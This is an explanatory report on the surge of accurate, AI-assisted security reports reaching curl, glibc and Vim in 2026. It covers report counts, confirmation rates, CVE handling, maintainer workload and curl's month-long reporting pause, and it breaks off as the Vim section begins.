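# Maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js on the flood of valid AI-found bug reports that curl described in April 2026

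## What Stenberg posted and who answered

curl is an open source program that moves data to and from internet addresses. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, works from Sweden with a small team of volunteers. In early April 2026 he wrote on LinkedIn that AI slop had stopped reaching the project. AI slop is the maintainers' name for AI-written security reports whose claims are invented or wrong, and a security report is a message telling a project that its code has a vulnerability, a fault that lets someone cross a security boundary the software should keep. In place of the slop, he wrote, came "an ever-increasing amount of really good security reports", almost all of them produced with AI help. According to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, an article from a Swedish electronics news site, he added that the reports came at a frequency curl had never seen and put the team "under serious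 load". Other maintainers (the people who review, fix and release a project's code) were telling him the same. In the discussion under the post, maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js backed him.

Eleven months earlier he had taken nearly the opposite view. In a May 2025 statement that the programmer Willison (2025) copied to his blog, Stenberg announced that curl would ban anyone who sent slop, and complained that the project had yet to see "a single valid security report done with AI help". The first large exception came that September, when the Australian security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a batch of AI-found faults. They led to 50 fixes, none of them for anything critical, according to Jan Tångring, an Elektroniktidningen journalist who posts on Slashdot as jantangring. Curl had therefore received good AI-assisted work half a year before the LinkedIn post. By the time of the post,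 such work was arriving week after week and the bad reports had stopped.

No account gives the exact day of Stenberg's LinkedIn post, but the first days of April are most likely, given dated statements from before and after it. On 20 March, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] March 20, 2026* told readers of his weekly email that obvious slop was still coming in, only less often than before. On 3 April, Willison (2026) published another remark of Stenberg's, that the slop tsunami had become a plain security report tsunami: "Less slop but lots of reports." The Register, a technology news site, quoted the LinkedIn post on 6 April, and Elektroniktidningen's article was circulating by 9 April. Stenberg has described his LinkedIn posts as occasional repeats of what he writes elsewhere, so this one may well be a reworking of the 3 April remark.

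Stenberg's wording grew stronger between those statements, from "less slop" to slop that was simply gone. His later wording is probably the most accurate. In the autumn he wrote that slop had been "practically gone" since the spring. He counted ten new reports in the week before 4 April, in Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 4, 2026*, and listed a probable flood of new ones under "Coming up".

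### The four projects

curl comes in two forms, a command-line tool and a library, libcurl, that other programs build in. The library is the reason a curl flaw matters so much. As Stenberg has pointed out, it runs in phones, tablets, cars, televisions, printers and game consoles, and in the online services those devices talk to. Most people who depend on it have never heard of it. Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Finding More Bugs Than Open-Source Teams Can Fight Off* (2026) put the team that looks after all this at Stenberg and six other volunteers.

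glibc, the GNU C Library, sits deeper still. On most Linux systems nearly every program calls it to reserve memory, open a file or look up a network name. Developers working under the GNU Project maintain it, some of them on the payroll of companies that sell Linux. A flaw in glibc can expose any program that uses the faulty function, including programs that run with full administrator rights.

Vim is a text editor popular with programmers and system administrators. Bram Moolenaar wrote it and led the project until his death in 2023; Christian Brabandt now leads a group of volunteers. Attackers can target an editor because people open files that strangers wrote. Just before Stenberg's post, CSO Online's *Vim and GNU Emacs* (2026) reported that Hung Nguyen, of the security company Calif, had found a Vim flaw using simple prompts to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The flaw let an attacker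 run code on a victim's machine once the victim opened a file. Eclectic's *Vim Vulnerabilities Fixed in Debian Unstable*, a university web page, compares Vim with a browser to explain why the danger is limited. A browser fetches hundreds of files from many servers without the user noticing, and any of them could be malicious. To attack Vim, someone has to get a malicious file into, for example, a code repository that people will deliberately install and then edit.

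Node.js runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, mostly on web servers. Volunteers and company employees develop it under the OpenJS Foundation, a non-profit. Because web servers answer requests from anyone on the internet, a fault that only crashes Node.js can take a site offline.

### From report to CVE

How heavy the "serious load" is depends on how much work each report causes. On 3 March 2026, a month before the post, someone using the name spectreglobalsec told the curl project that curl could leak a login token to the wrong server. The token is a piece of text that proves the user has permission to access a server. According to GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, the leak could happen when the first server redirected curl to a second one and the user's file of stored logins had an entry for the second.

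The report came in through HackerOne, a commercial platform on which curl, Node.js and others receive security reports. Stenberg explained that curl had moved its reports to the code-hosting site GitHub when it ended its bug bounty (money for people who report vulnerabilities), decided that the move was a mistake, and returned to HackerOne on 1 March without restoring the bounty. On HackerOne, only the reporter and curl's security team can see a report while the team works on it.

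The team then triages the report by checking the claim, judging its severity and deciding what to do. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) described this routine as it stood the previous September. Someone usually answered within the hour. Several of the team's seven members then questioned the reporter and ran any test code, which took from a few hours to several days. Most reports at that time went no further. Many described no security problem, and the team closed them quickly. Others described real bugs that were no use to an attacker, and the team moved those to the public bug tracker.

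It is hard to tell a harmless bug from a vulnerability, and the answer depends on the project's threat model, which states which attacks the project defends against and which it does not. Stenberg's rough test for would-be reporters is that if the documentation describes the behaviour, it probably isn't a vulnerability. Even experienced maintainers change their minds. Stenberg recounted in Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026* that two weeks after the LinkedIn post, he confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the coming release, then withdrew the confirmation and called it "just a bug".

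If the fault is a vulnerability, the team and the reporter agree on a severity of low, medium, high or critical. The grade depends on details like those of a flaw that Luna Tong of the AI company Anthropic found with the company's scanning service for open source code and reported on 15 September 2026. The victim uploads a file to a malicious server over HTTP/2, which carries several transfers on one connection. The server pauses the upload, then cancels it. curl shuts the transfer down but keeps the memory address of the transfer's record, and the application soon frees that memory. While cleaning up, curl receives more data from the server, the data lands at the old address, and curl runs whatever instructions the attacker has placed there.

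Stenberg and his colleagues rated the flaw no higher than "high", although it could let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, which is about as bad as outcomes get. They weighed how plausible the attack was as well as its worst result. The upload has to be close to 135 kilobytes. The attacker has to know the victim's processor type, predict a pattern of memory use that differs between Linux distributions, and fit the payload into about 23 bytes. An attempt would most likely cause a crash. Another team could reasonably have graded the flaw differently.

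The severity rating then determines the length of the embargo, the period in which maintainers keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix. When Stenberg posted, curl's practice was to add fixes for low and medium vulnerabilities to its public code among ordinary changes, without mentioning security. It held back fixes for high and critical ones until about 48 hours before the release, when it published them for testing because its test systems work only on public code. By Stenberg's count, only two of about eighty vulnerabilities in five years had rated above medium. The team confirmed the flaw Anthropic found within hours, gave it the stricter treatment reserved for high and critical vulnerabilities, and cut the release cycle from eight weeks to six. Stenberg announced that no details would appear before 14 October, though Linux distributors and paying support customers would hear in advance.

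The last stage involves a lot of paperwork. The team writes an advisory that describes the flaw, the versions affected, and the code changes that introduced and fixed it. It also assigns a CVE, a public identifier for the vulnerability. curl can do this itself because it is a CNA, an organisation authorised to assign CVEs for its own software. The token leak became CVE-2026-3783. According to the timeline in curl's *token leak with redirect and netrc* (2026), the project alerted the distributors on 8 March and published the advisory with the fixed release on 11 March, eight days after the report arrived. A release happened to be due, but a less urgent flaw that arrives just after a release can wait up to 56 days for the next one.

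Maintainers can't avoid this work by dismissing small vulnerabilities, because the CVE system has an appeals process. If curl refuses to give a real vulnerability an identifier, Stenberg expects somebody else to issue one. Since 26 October 2026, the project has handled low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly, a change he attributed entirely to the volume of reports.

### What the thread contains

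This gives some weight to a reply to the post from Steve M. Hernandez, a code security specialist, who wrote that good reports at a higher frequency still demand "triage capacity and decision consistency". He added, "The bar is moving from filtering noise to keeping pace with real signal." A maintainer can often reject an invented report quickly but has to test a credible one, even if the bug turns out to be harmless. If the report is confirmed, the team also has to discuss its severity, write a patch and publish an advisory. Better reports can therefore take a team more time than bad ones did, even if the number stays the same, and at curl the number was rising too. Consistency also gets harder as a tired team judges more borderline cases. A small example is the seventh vulnerability, which Stenberg confirmed and then withdrew.

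Willy Tarreau also replied. He leads HAProxy, software that spreads incoming web traffic across several servers. He also follows the Linux kernel's security list, and Willison (2026) quoted him at length about it on 3 April. Elektroniktidningen reports that Tarreau, like Stenberg, had seen the same flaw reported several days in a row, and quotes his view that embargoes are pointless for flaws that widely available tools can find.

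Support from the maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js made the post notable, but it is much less well documented than the post itself. Elektroniktidningen's article, the main public account of the thread, neither names nor quotes these maintainers, so who answered for each project and what they wrote remains unknown. "Backed him" might mean that they too saw more reports, that they saw better ones, or that their own slop had stopped.

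*High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), a fuller account from 22 April, also lists glibc among the projects that had confirmed the trend to Stenberg, but not Vim or Node.js. Their absence gives little reason to doubt that they saw the trend, since a maintainer who had already agreed on LinkedIn had no particular reason to do it again. But a comment thread is a weak sample in any case, because people who share a complaint are the most likely to reply to it, and maintainers who received few reports that month had little to add. The projects' own advisories and report counts are a better test.

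The accounts also leave room for disagreement, starting with how many of the reports are right, because a "really good" report is not necessarily a confirmed vulnerability. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, called the quality high in a week when one report in seven had proved to be a vulnerability, and noted that many described plain bugs or unclear documentation. A valid report describes a real fault, which may be a bug or a vulnerability, so a project can receive more valid reports while its confirmed rate, the share it accepts as vulnerabilities, stays low.

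The cause of the shift is also debatable. In the post, Stenberg credited better tools, writing that HackerOne had done "basically nothing new" and that projects that do not use it saw the same shift. But curl had stopped paying for vulnerabilities only about two months before, and in February, according to LWN, a news site for Linux developers, he had himself suggested that people were sending slop for the money. Tarreau sees no point in embargoes for flaws that common tools can find, but six months later curl kept an AI-found flaw under embargo for four weeks because it judged the danger to users too great. Stenberg also said that proprietary code is probably affected in the same way, which is harder to check because a company can keep its code and the reports it receives private.

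## Curl's account: how many reports arrive, how many are right and what they cost

Stenberg argues that curl gets too many accurate reports for its team to process, and that the team can't turn them away because some describe real vulnerabilities. He has published figures to support this since April. Outsiders can check the CVE totals, which are public. The confirmed rate is weaker evidence because it depends on how the team distinguishes vulnerabilities from other bugs, and the team changed its criteria during the year.

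### How many reports arrive

curl received 181 security reports in 2025. That agrees with the three or four a week that Stenberg mentioned in September of that year, and it was already more than double the rate of earlier years. By mid-April 2026 a report came every 20 hours on average, he wrote in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026), a blog post from 26 May about the strain on the team, put the rate at more than one a day, double that of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. The figures fit together well enough. Twice 181 is 362, or about one a day, and one report every 20 hours would make 438 in a full year.

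Single weeks differ from the averages, and curl had already been through weeks as busy as April's. Stenberg counted twelve HackerOne reports in a week just before Christmas (*[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*), more than the ten and the seven he counted in the first two weeks of April. The team confirmed none of the twelve, and several were slop. In spring the busy weeks followed one another, and most of the reports deserved a proper reading.

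The number of reports then dropped for a week in June and stayed low in the first half of August. From the weekend of 17 October, about ten reports arrived every day, and Stenberg spent most of the following week sorting, answering, fixing and dismissing them, according to *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. At that rate, curl would have received as many reports in eighteen days as in all of 2025. The number was down to eight in the week that ended on 21 November.

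In *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*, Stenberg called those eight "a somewhat more sensible rate". But eight a week is one every 21 hours, almost the same pace he had called an avalanche in April. Seven reports had been part of "another intense week" in April but came as a relief in August. His adjectives therefore don't track volume well, although they may reflect how tired the team was and how many older reports it still had to deal with.

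A few well-equipped finders cause some of the peaks. Aisle, a company that searches code for vulnerabilities with AI, had sent most of the reports that were waiting for the team in early September, Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026*. In November Anthropic sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg later reported in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026* that curl had received more than 50 reports on GitHub in under four weeks, but he had copied Anthropic's 45 there himself and didn't say whether the total included them. Most reports, though, come from people who have never sent the project anything before, Stenberg wrote in a guide for reporters.

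In *"ignore the slop"* (Stenberg, 2026), a post from 22 October, Stenberg also says he is sure that AI had a part in every one of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months. He infers this from their wording, length and detail, since reporters rarely say which tool they used. He is probably right about the great majority, but this evidence can't distinguish a flaw that a model found from one that a person found and asked a model to write up.

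### How many are right

In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg wrote that 15 to 16% of reports were confirmed. That seems low for reports he had just called really good.

Reports can be good even when few are confirmed. In the week of 11 April, the team confirmed one report in seven, and Stenberg still called the quality high. For example, a report might show that curl returns a wrong result when a program combines two unusual options, and include a script that reproduces it. The claim is true, the team can test it in minutes, and fixing the fault improves curl. But an attacker gains nothing from the fault, so the report lowers the confirmed rate as much as an invented one would.

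A small detail can determine whether a bug helps an attacker. In June curl fixed three bugs that involved a dot at the end of a host name. One concerned cookies, which are data that a website asks a visitor's program to store and send back. A site at example.co.uk may set a cookie for itself but not for all of co.uk, because every other site under co.uk would then receive it. curl checks for this, but a dot at the end of the name defeated the check, and the team published the bug as a vulnerability. Another bug affected how curl checks certificates, which prove a server's identity. When a dot followed a numerical address, curl treated the address as a name and applied the looser rules that it uses for names. Stenberg described that bug as a mistake to fix and did not call it a vulnerability.

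Stenberg, posting as bagder, said that curl's bounty received 520 reports in its first six years, of which 78 (15%) were vulnerabilities and 104 were bugs without a security effect. The confirmed rate in April 2026 was therefore normal for curl, and it looked good because the months before had been so bad. In the last two full weeks before New Year, the team confirmed one of the 21 reports that came in through HackerOne, and in February Stenberg guessed that slop made up between 30 and 70% of submissions.

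The main gain over the early years is in reports that identified bugs, which rose from 20% in the six-year totals to about 43% in most of 2026, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), a post from 18 November. With vulnerabilities included, the share of reports that led to a real fault rose from 35% to nearly 60%. The second figure is rough because it combines a confirmed rate from April with a bug share from a longer period. By that estimate, about two in five reports still identified neither a vulnerability nor a bug. Stenberg's description of the reports in October as typically accurate is compatible with this only if he meant that reporters correctly described what they observed, which can include intended behavior.

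### From reports to CVEs

If curl receives a report every 20 hours all year and 15.5% of the reports are vulnerabilities, it should end the year with about 68 vulnerabilities. Stenberg's forecast on 22 April was closer to 50. He was either being cautious or allowing for a slow start to the year, since reports had become rarer for a while in February. He raised the forecast to about 60 in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026* and to more than 70 a week later, in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. By then curl was on course for more CVEs in the first half of 2026 than in the three previous years combined.

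By 17 November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, Stenberg wrote in *Actual curl rewrites in rust*. Six weeks of the year remained, and curl had refused all reports throughout July. A rise in the number of reports is a more likely explanation for the total going so far past 68 than a rise in the share confirmed. Curl received many times as many reports in October as in April, while the team was getting stricter about what it confirmed.

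The number of vulnerabilities per release has also grown. Stenberg noted in *[Daniel's week] May 8, 2026* that April's release had eight, the most since a security audit in 2016. The next release had 18, an all-time record, according to *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026*. He reported in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026* that the latest release had raised the record to 24, despite the shortened cycle.

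| curl release | Date in 2026 | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 8.20.0 | 29 April | 8 |
| 8.21.0 | 24 June | 18 |
| 8.22.0 | 2 September | 10, including one in the companion tool wcurl |
| 8.23.0 | 14 October | 24 |
| 8.24.0 | due 9 December | 18 pending on 14 November |

With the ten or so from January and March, the releases include slightly more than 81 vulnerabilities. The total exceeds 81 mainly because the team had confirmed at least five of the January vulnerabilities in December 2025.

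Few of these flaws are recent. CVE-2026-8932, published in June, had been in curl since March 2001, longer than any other flaw the project had published. The median curl vulnerability is more than six years old when the project announces it. Stenberg has suggested watching that median age for a sign that the flood is ending. As long as people keep finding flaws from ten or twenty years ago, the code probably contains more of them, but if most newly found flaws were recent, that would mean the old ones were running out. At the end of June the median had not started to drop significantly.

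### What Mythos and OSS-Scanner found

Most reports come from strangers using unknown tools, so it is hard to judge how well any particular tool works. Two scans by Anthropic's systems are an exception, because curl published the outcome of every claimed vulnerability.

In April, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release on the grounds that it was dangerously good at finding security flaws. The company offered open source projects access through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg accepted, but after he had waited for weeks, someone who already had access ran the scan for him. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the results, which reached him on 6 May. The scan covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", a label that amused Stenberg because nobody at curl had confirmed anything yet. After some hours of work, curl's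 security team accepted one of the five as a low-severity vulnerability. Three others described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the last was just a bug. The scan also listed about twenty faults as ordinary bugs, and almost none of them were false alarms.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing". One scan of one program was weak evidence for that, and he acknowledged that the model might do much better on other code. curl was also an unusually hard test because much of what was easy to find had already been fixed. In the preceding eight to ten months, AI tools from Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more CVEs. An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits had a similar experience in June, when a week of searching in cooperation with OpenAI produced 22 issues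 and one confirmed vulnerability.

In September, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner found the HTTP/2 flaw that could let a server run code on a victim's machine. This is evidence against the idea that stronger tools had little left to find in curl. It doesn't settle how good Mythos was in May, because Anthropic does not appear to say which model the service uses.

Because of that find, Max Dymond, one of curl's maintainers, enrolled the project in the OSS-Scanner programme in late October. On 5 November an automated email reported 45 vulnerabilities. Anthropic's analysis rated one of them medium and 44 low, and listed 23 ordinary bugs separately. Stenberg filed the 45 on GitHub over several days so that his colleagues wouldn't get them all at once. They confirmed five (11%) as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining report recommended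 replacing correct code with a version that would have created the vulnerability it described.

Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) pointed to something that needed fixing. A year earlier, Stenberg and his colleagues had worked through 809 possible issues from ZeroPath and Aisle, and about 15% had been real problems, he wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. If the older lists had been filtered less, that would explain some of the improvement, but the improvement is too large for it to explain all of it. The share of findings that were vulnerabilities, 11%, is below curl's average for 2026, partly because the team had begun to turn down unlikely problems that it would once have rated low. The same 45 findings might therefore have produced more CVEs in April.

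Stenberg thought the reports were good but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". He found the flaws so trivial that he might reconsider taking part. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when he wrote.

### What the reports still get wrong

On 6 October Stenberg told a meeting of Netnod, a Swedish internet infrastructure organisation, that AI is great at finding bugs but "still weak at understanding security context" (*High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg, 2026). A model can establish from the source code alone that a function misbehaves, but deciding whether that matters for security requires knowing who can trigger the fault and what they gain. For a library, this depends on how other people's programs use it, which curl's maintainers don't fully know either.

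Many of the autumn reports went wrong at this point. libcurl has hundreds of options, which a programmer can combine in almost endless ways, and AI tools keep trying new combinations until something unexpected happens. According to *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026), hardly any of these combinations would occur in a real program. In other cases the fault happens every time, so any programmer who used such a combination would notice it at once. Attackers also usually control the server's responses but not the application's options. Most of them therefore can't exploit a fault that depends on a bizarre choice of options, unless some application has already made that choice.

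Reports that get severity wrong mostly overstate it. Stenberg considers it "basically unheard of" for a reporter to understate a problem. People overstated their findings long before AI, and he says that human reporters are also bad at judging severity. But a person who used to spend two weeks on one exaggerated claim can now send many with an AI tool.

In *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*, Stenberg said a 736-line report was probably the record for that week. By October every report ran to hundreds of lines, often giving the same explanation several times. He asks reporters to write the first paragraph themselves, in a few sentences, partly as a test, because someone who can't explain the problem briefly hasn't understood it and shouldn't send the report yet.

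Duplicates also take up time. Several people using similar tools on the same code find the same flaw, often within days of each other, and each sends a detailed report. The team has to read enough of each one to recognise the duplicate. Stenberg warns would-be reporters that an overloaded project may already have seen their discovery seven times.

The tools have also made it easier to write a reproducer, the script or small program in a good report that makes the fault appear. Writing one could once be the most difficult part of a reporter's job, but Stenberg says that it now takes "a prompt or two". In April he complained that very few reporters ever helped to fix what they had found, and his October slides repeat the point. Anthropic's November reports often included patches, and a few were almost exactly right, but in most cases a maintainer had to work out the fix from an overlong text.

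Curl still gets occasional ordinary slop. In August the team banned a reporter whose AI, in Stenberg's view, had "grossly misled" them, as he wrote in *[Daniel's week] August 14, 2026*. Such reports were rare enough by then for him to treat this one as news.

### How serious the flaws are

Nearly all of the vulnerabilities are minor. In late May curl had twelve waiting for publication, all rated low or medium, and Stenberg took comfort that "almost no one finds terrible vulnerabilities". The last one curl had rated high was from October 2023. Over the past few years the team could quickly tell that more than 90% of all submissions were below high severity.

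The quiet spell ended with the HTTP/2 flaw, which became CVE-2026-92392 and brought release 8.23.0 forward. Stenberg called the flaw one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time. The other 23 vulnerabilities in the release were less serious.

The team had to read hundreds of reports to find the one high-severity flaw among 81 vulnerabilities, because nobody knew in advance which report would describe it. That justifies reading reports and sorting them quickly, even if, as a sceptic could say, only that flaw really endangered users. It doesn't show that each minor flaw deserves its own CVE and advisory, and by October Stenberg doubted that they all do. He wrote that some of the CVE work saved no users and only made work for curl and for everyone who then had to act on it. He can't simply drop this work because of the CVE appeals process.

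curl is written in C, which lets programmers make memory mistakes that newer languages such as Rust prevent. By Stenberg's count, only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities, about 17%, were mistakes that a safer language would probably have avoided. The HTTP/2 flaw, the most dangerous case, was probably one of them.

### What the work costs

According to the October slides, each report takes "hours to days", and better reports take longer. Once the team has confirmed a fault, the fix is usually quick.

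Nobody at curl has published the total hours spent on reports, but a cautious guess is four hours per report on average, counting everybody who works on it. At one report a day, that is 28 hours a week, or most of a full-time job. At ten a day, the rate in October, it is 280 hours a week, enough to occupy seven people full time, which was the size of the whole security team in 2025.

Much of the load falls on Stenberg. He has worked full time on curl since 2019, normally about fifty hours a week, including late evenings. In *The pressure* he wrote that he was working more than ever before, that security reports took up almost all of his days, and that his wife had, for the first time, voiced concern about his hours. He thought he might soon have to work less, and he worried about his colleagues. He also admitted the pressure is mostly mental. The team could ignore the reports, but its members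 feel responsible for software that runs on billions of devices.

Other work has had to wait. In June Stenberg apologised on curl's mailing list for not reviewing as many proposed changes as he wanted before the deadline for new features. The team stopped assessing reports for a few days before the September and October releases to get them out in good order. By 20 October Stenberg was describing all the key maintainers as "strained, overloaded and brought to the brink". That week curl limited each contributor to two open code proposals at a time, after a steep rise in AI-assisted proposals of uneven quality.

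Each valid report also lets curl fix something, and a fair number of volunteers now pick up reported bugs and send fixes. By November, the project had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, more than in any earlier year. Maintainers have to review those fixes too, so Stenberg now spends some of the time he used to spend on reports reviewing other people's code, which he considers a good thing on balance.

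*curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026), published on 15 June, announced the team's most drastic step, which was to accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until the morning of 3 August. The HackerOne form would close and nobody would act on emails. Customers with paid support contracts would still get help, but anyone else with an emergency would have to wait until August. The next release would also be delayed by two weeks.

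July went better than Stenberg had feared. Within days the maintainers felt relieved, and they went back to reviewing features, improving documentation and taking holidays, according to *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026). One person sent a report to his private address, and he ignored it. The organisation above curl in the CVE system had warned him that the rules require an answer within 72 hours for some critical vulnerabilities, but no such case came up. No company bought a support contract to keep its access to the team during July. Stenberg took this to mean commercial users weren't worried. It also suggests they won't readily pay for the extra developers he has been asking for.

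When the form reopened, the first report came in after half an hour, but the expected backlog did not follow. Only seven reports arrived that week, and the team had confirmed one, a low-severity bug, when Stenberg wrote *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. If reporters had kept finding bugs at the spring rate and saved them for a month, more than thirty reports would have arrived. Some reporters may have lost interest or moved to other projects. Others may have held their findings back for longer, since the queue was long again by early September.

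The pause seems to conflict with what Stenberg wrote in October, when people advised him to ignore AI-found reports and he replied that this "cannot be done". He argued, with good reason, that although no law obliges an open source project to fix its flaws, leaving real ones open would betray its users, damage its reputation and break its promises to paying customers. Yet curl ignored reports for a month, and he saw no sign of harm, although he conceded in August that it was too early to know. The two positions are consistent if delaying work on reports does much less harm than refusing them. A flaw that has been in the code for six years does little extra damage in one more month, provided that no attacker finds it in that time. The HTTP/2 flaw is a more worrying case. If Anthropic's report had been ready on 1 July instead of in September, the reporting form would have been closed, and the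 team would not have started on the report for almost five weeks.

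## What glibc and Vim reported, and what their advisories show

Stenberg publishes running totals of the reports that curl receives. The maintainers of glibc and Vim don't, so readers have to use their advisories to check their support for him. The number of glibc advisories rose steeply in 2026. Vim's are harder to count, but one covers a flaw whose finder published the AI prompt, the dates and the maintainers' response.

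### glibc's advisories

The glibc developers' only known statements about AI-found reports are two from April, which supported Stenberg but included no figures.

Each glibc advisory covers a single CVE, and the numbering restarts every January. The project's advisory folder holds five for 2023, eight for 2024 and five for 2025. In *The GNU C Library security advisories update for 2026-11-11*, the glibc developer Adhemerval Zanella Netto (2026) announced numbers 27 and 28. The project had therefore published more advisories in just over ten months than in the previous three years combined.

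| Date in 2026 | glibc advisories so far that year |
|---|---|
| End of January | 3 |
| 30 March | 7 |
| 20 April | 10 |
| 11 August | 14 |
| 27 August | 15 |
| 11 November | 28 |

When the glibc maintainer replied to Stenberg, the project had already published more advisories in 2026 than in all of 2025. That fits the reply, but it was weak evidence at the time. The total had reached eight in 2024 mainly because researchers found three flaws together in the system-logging code and four in a caching service, and the seven advisories published by the end of March 2026 could have come from a couple of similar clusters. The autumn figures are much harder to explain that way, because half of the year's advisories came out between 27 August and 11 November and they concern unrelated functions, including those for opening files, formatting sums of money and matching regular expressions.

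curl also had a quieter summer and a very busy October. The same finders, or the same new tools, may have been behind both peaks, though two projects are too few to be sure.

### Three flaws from March

glibc credits three of the spring flaws to one person, Rocket Ma. All three became public within a week in March, some weeks before the project announced them in advisories.

The first, CVE-2026-4046, is in iconv, the function that converts text from one character encoding to another. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-4046* (2026), some text in IBM1390 or IBM1399, two encodings for Japanese, made the function fail an assertion, a check that stops the program when something happens that the programmer thought impossible. An attacker could crash a server by getting it to convert such text. The fault had been in glibc for more than twenty years, since version 2.3.3. Administrators who don't use the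 two encodings can protect their systems by deleting them.

CVE-2026-5450 is in scanf, which reads input according to a pattern the programmer supplies. With one pattern, scanf reads up to a set number of characters and allocates the memory for them itself. If that limit was above 1,024, scanf sometimes had to enlarge the memory while reading and could calculate a size one byte too small, so the last character overwrote a byte of neighbouring memory. The fault dates from version 2.7, released in 2007. In *The GNU C Library security advisories update for 2026-04-20*, Carlos O'Donell (2026) explained that an attacker needs control of the input and a program whose limit causes this error. He added that the pattern "does not appear to have notable use" in the major Linux distributions.

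The oldest of the three is CVE-2026-5928, which goes back to 1999. A program that has read one character too many can use the function ungetwc to put it back. glibc keeps the text's raw bytes in one buffer and its decoded characters in another, and ungetwc checked its position in the wrong one. It could then read memory from before the start of the buffer, which might crash the program or expose a little of its data. Exposing data requires an encoding in which the same byte can be a whole character or part of a longer one, and O'Donell noted that the standard Unicode encodings don't allow that.

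Outside experts disagreed about how serious these faults were. The US cybersecurity agency CISA scored the iconv flaw 7.5 out of 10, which counts as high, and GCVE's *CVE-2026-5928* (2026) lists the same CISA score for the ungetwc flaw. Red Hat, which sells Linux, called both moderate. The gap was even wider for the scanf flaw, for which GCVE lists a set of ratings that works out to 9.8 alongside a "medium" from the Linux distribution Ubuntu.

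The scoring system explains much of this. Whoever scores a flaw in a library has to imagine a program that uses it, and the high scores assume a program that passes untrusted input directly to the faulty function. Red Hat and Ubuntu can check the programs they ship, so their ratings are probably the better guide for most users, although nobody can check all the private software that relies on glibc.

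Even a moderate flaw in glibc makes work for many people. By September, Red Hat had marked 3,048 product entries as fixed for the iconv flaw alone. Siemens had to list several of its industrial controllers as affected.

### Did AI find them?

Nobody has documented that AI helped find the three glibc flaws. Xi Ruoyao, who maintains packages for Linux From Scratch, a guide to building a Linux system from source code, opened a ticket titled *fix CVE-2026-4046, CVE-2026-5450, and CVE-2026-5928 in glibc*. Xi wrote there of not being a fan of "AI assisted" vulnerability mining, "but ... it already happens". Xi evidently presumed that AI had helped, but gave no evidence. The CVE records for the iconv and ungetwc flaws have a "discovery" field that reads "UNKNOWN", but that field is for whether the finder worked inside or outside the project, so it wouldn't show whether the finder used AI.

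The presumption is reasonable, because three faults in rarely used parts of old code, all from one finder in one week, look like the result of a systematic search. But people searched code systematically long before language models, and a skilled person with a free month could have found these faults.

Later advisories also suggest that people were working through the library piece by piece. In August, *The GNU C Library security advisories update for 2026-04-28* (Zanella Netto, 2026), which reused an old subject line, announced two flaws in wordexp, a function that expands abbreviations in file names. Two people known only as storm and shinobu had reported them. On 8 September, Ubuntu fixed six glibc flaws (*USN-8737-1*, 2026), including those two and a pair of nearly identical faults in two more converters for Japanese text. The scanf flaw that glibc announced in November came from the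 same 1999 code change as the ungetwc flaw. Some of these pairs may have come about because someone read about one fault and asked an AI tool to look for similar ones nearby.

The clearest sign of AI is in advisory 15. Siddhesh Poyarekar (2026), in *The GNU C Library security advisory update for 2026-08-27*, credited it to "AISLE in partnership with Red Hat". Aisle is the company whose AI-found reports filled curl's queue that summer. The flaw is in fopen, the function that opens files, and exposes only programs that let an attacker choose part of the text that tells fopen how to open a file. Poyarekar didn't mention AI, but given Aisle's business it would be surprising if the company hadn't used it.

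### Who decides what counts

Like curl, glibc is a CNA, so its maintainers are the first to decide whether a report describes a vulnerability, and they write the official description if it does. This helps because few outsiders know the code as well. But an overworked team could reduce its load by calling more faults ordinary bugs, and outsiders would notice only if a reporter complained or appealed.

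The glibc developers don't seem to have done that. One of the April advisories concerns a function for NIS, an old system for sharing user accounts across a network, which glibc had deprecated years earlier and kept only for legacy users. A week later, *The GNU C Library security advisories update for 2026-04-28* (O'Donell, 2026) announced another advisory about deprecated functions. Poyarekar wrote that applications in common distributions don't use fopen in the dangerous way, yet the flaw still got a CVE. So a stricter project might have fixed some of the 28 as plain bugs. This would explain the rise only if glibc had been stricter in 2025, and there is no sign that it was.

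Being a CNA doesn't give glibc control over the severity scores its flaws receive. Its spring advisories had no scores, and CISA added scores of its own. The project included its own scores in the August fopen advisory (4.9) and the November scanf advisory (4.8). The developers may have started scoring flaws themselves because the outside scores were so high.

### Vim and the Calif finding

It is unclear who answered Stenberg for Vim. Christian Brabandt, who leads the project, was handling security reports during those same days, and his messages show both sides of the change Stenberg described.

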